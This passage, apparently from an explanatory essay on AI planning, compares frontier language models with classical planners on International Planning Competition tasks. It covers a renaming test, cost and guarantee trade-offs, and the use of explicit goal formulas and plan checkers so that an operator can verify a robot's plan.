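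An operator could test whether her own agent's list controls what it does by editing the list during a run. Suppose the robot can also reach room 2 through a storeroom. If she changes "hall" to "storeroom" in item 3 and the robot changes its route, the list controlled that choice. If she deletes the list and the robot behaves as before, the list may only have described what the robot was doing. She would have to repeat the test in different situations, because an agent might follow an edit early in a job but ignore the same edit after a hundred steps of other work.

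### Can the model do all the planning?

Kambhampati and colleagues' title begins with the words "LLMs Can't Plan". It was a fair summary of the evidence in early 2024, but it is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than a thousand steps. The language models had no access to tools, and VAL checked every plan. The results, which include a Gemini model from 2026, are as follows:

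| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the results of Drew McDermott's renaming test on a large scale. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the files with a random string. GPT-5 then solved a quarter fewer problems, so it had been relying on what the words meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. It often recognised familiar puzzles such as Sokoban despite the new names, but it did almost as well in the four domains that it never recognised.

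So a user who only wants a plan and accepts the electricity cost can reasonably ask a language model for one. Newer models probably do even better. Laule and colleagues did find that a planner helped, but they used open-weight models and problems written in English.

Classical planners still have some advantages over language models. They ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Some of them can guarantee the shortest plan or, given enough time, prove that no plan exists. A language model can do neither, and it may return a convincing plan that doesn't work when it can't solve a task.

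Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu also fail on different tasks. In a domain about collecting spanners, Gemini solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In one about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Running both on every task and keeping any plan that VAL accepted would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks.

Jendrik Seipp, one of the three researchers, suggests instead having a language model write components for a planner. In the abstract of a talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, he writes that using the model itself as the planner is still rarely the best choice. He argues that having it write components is faster and cheaper, and that the planner can keep guarantees such as optimality.

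Corrêa and colleagues removed the planner but kept the goal, giving every model the domain and goal in PDDL, so none of this is evidence against explicit goals. They needed a formal goal to count the successes. Without one, someone would have had to read each plan, some of them hundreds of steps long, and decide whether it did what the task required.

Even if a model always found a valid plan, the operator would still want to know which goal the plan achieved. No matter who or what wrote the plan, a goal formula lets her notice before the robot moves that the vase is missing from the goal, and lets a colleague who distrusts the model check the plan with an independent program.

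However, if the operator asks the robot in English not to break anything, a language model may also steer it round a lamp that no predicate mentions, which a planner working from the formula cannot do. She can combine the two approaches by giving the model her request in English and having a checker reject any plan that fails to deliver the parcel or breaks the vase. The lamp's safety then depends on the model's judgement, while the checker protects the vase as long as the domain file describes the doorway correctly.
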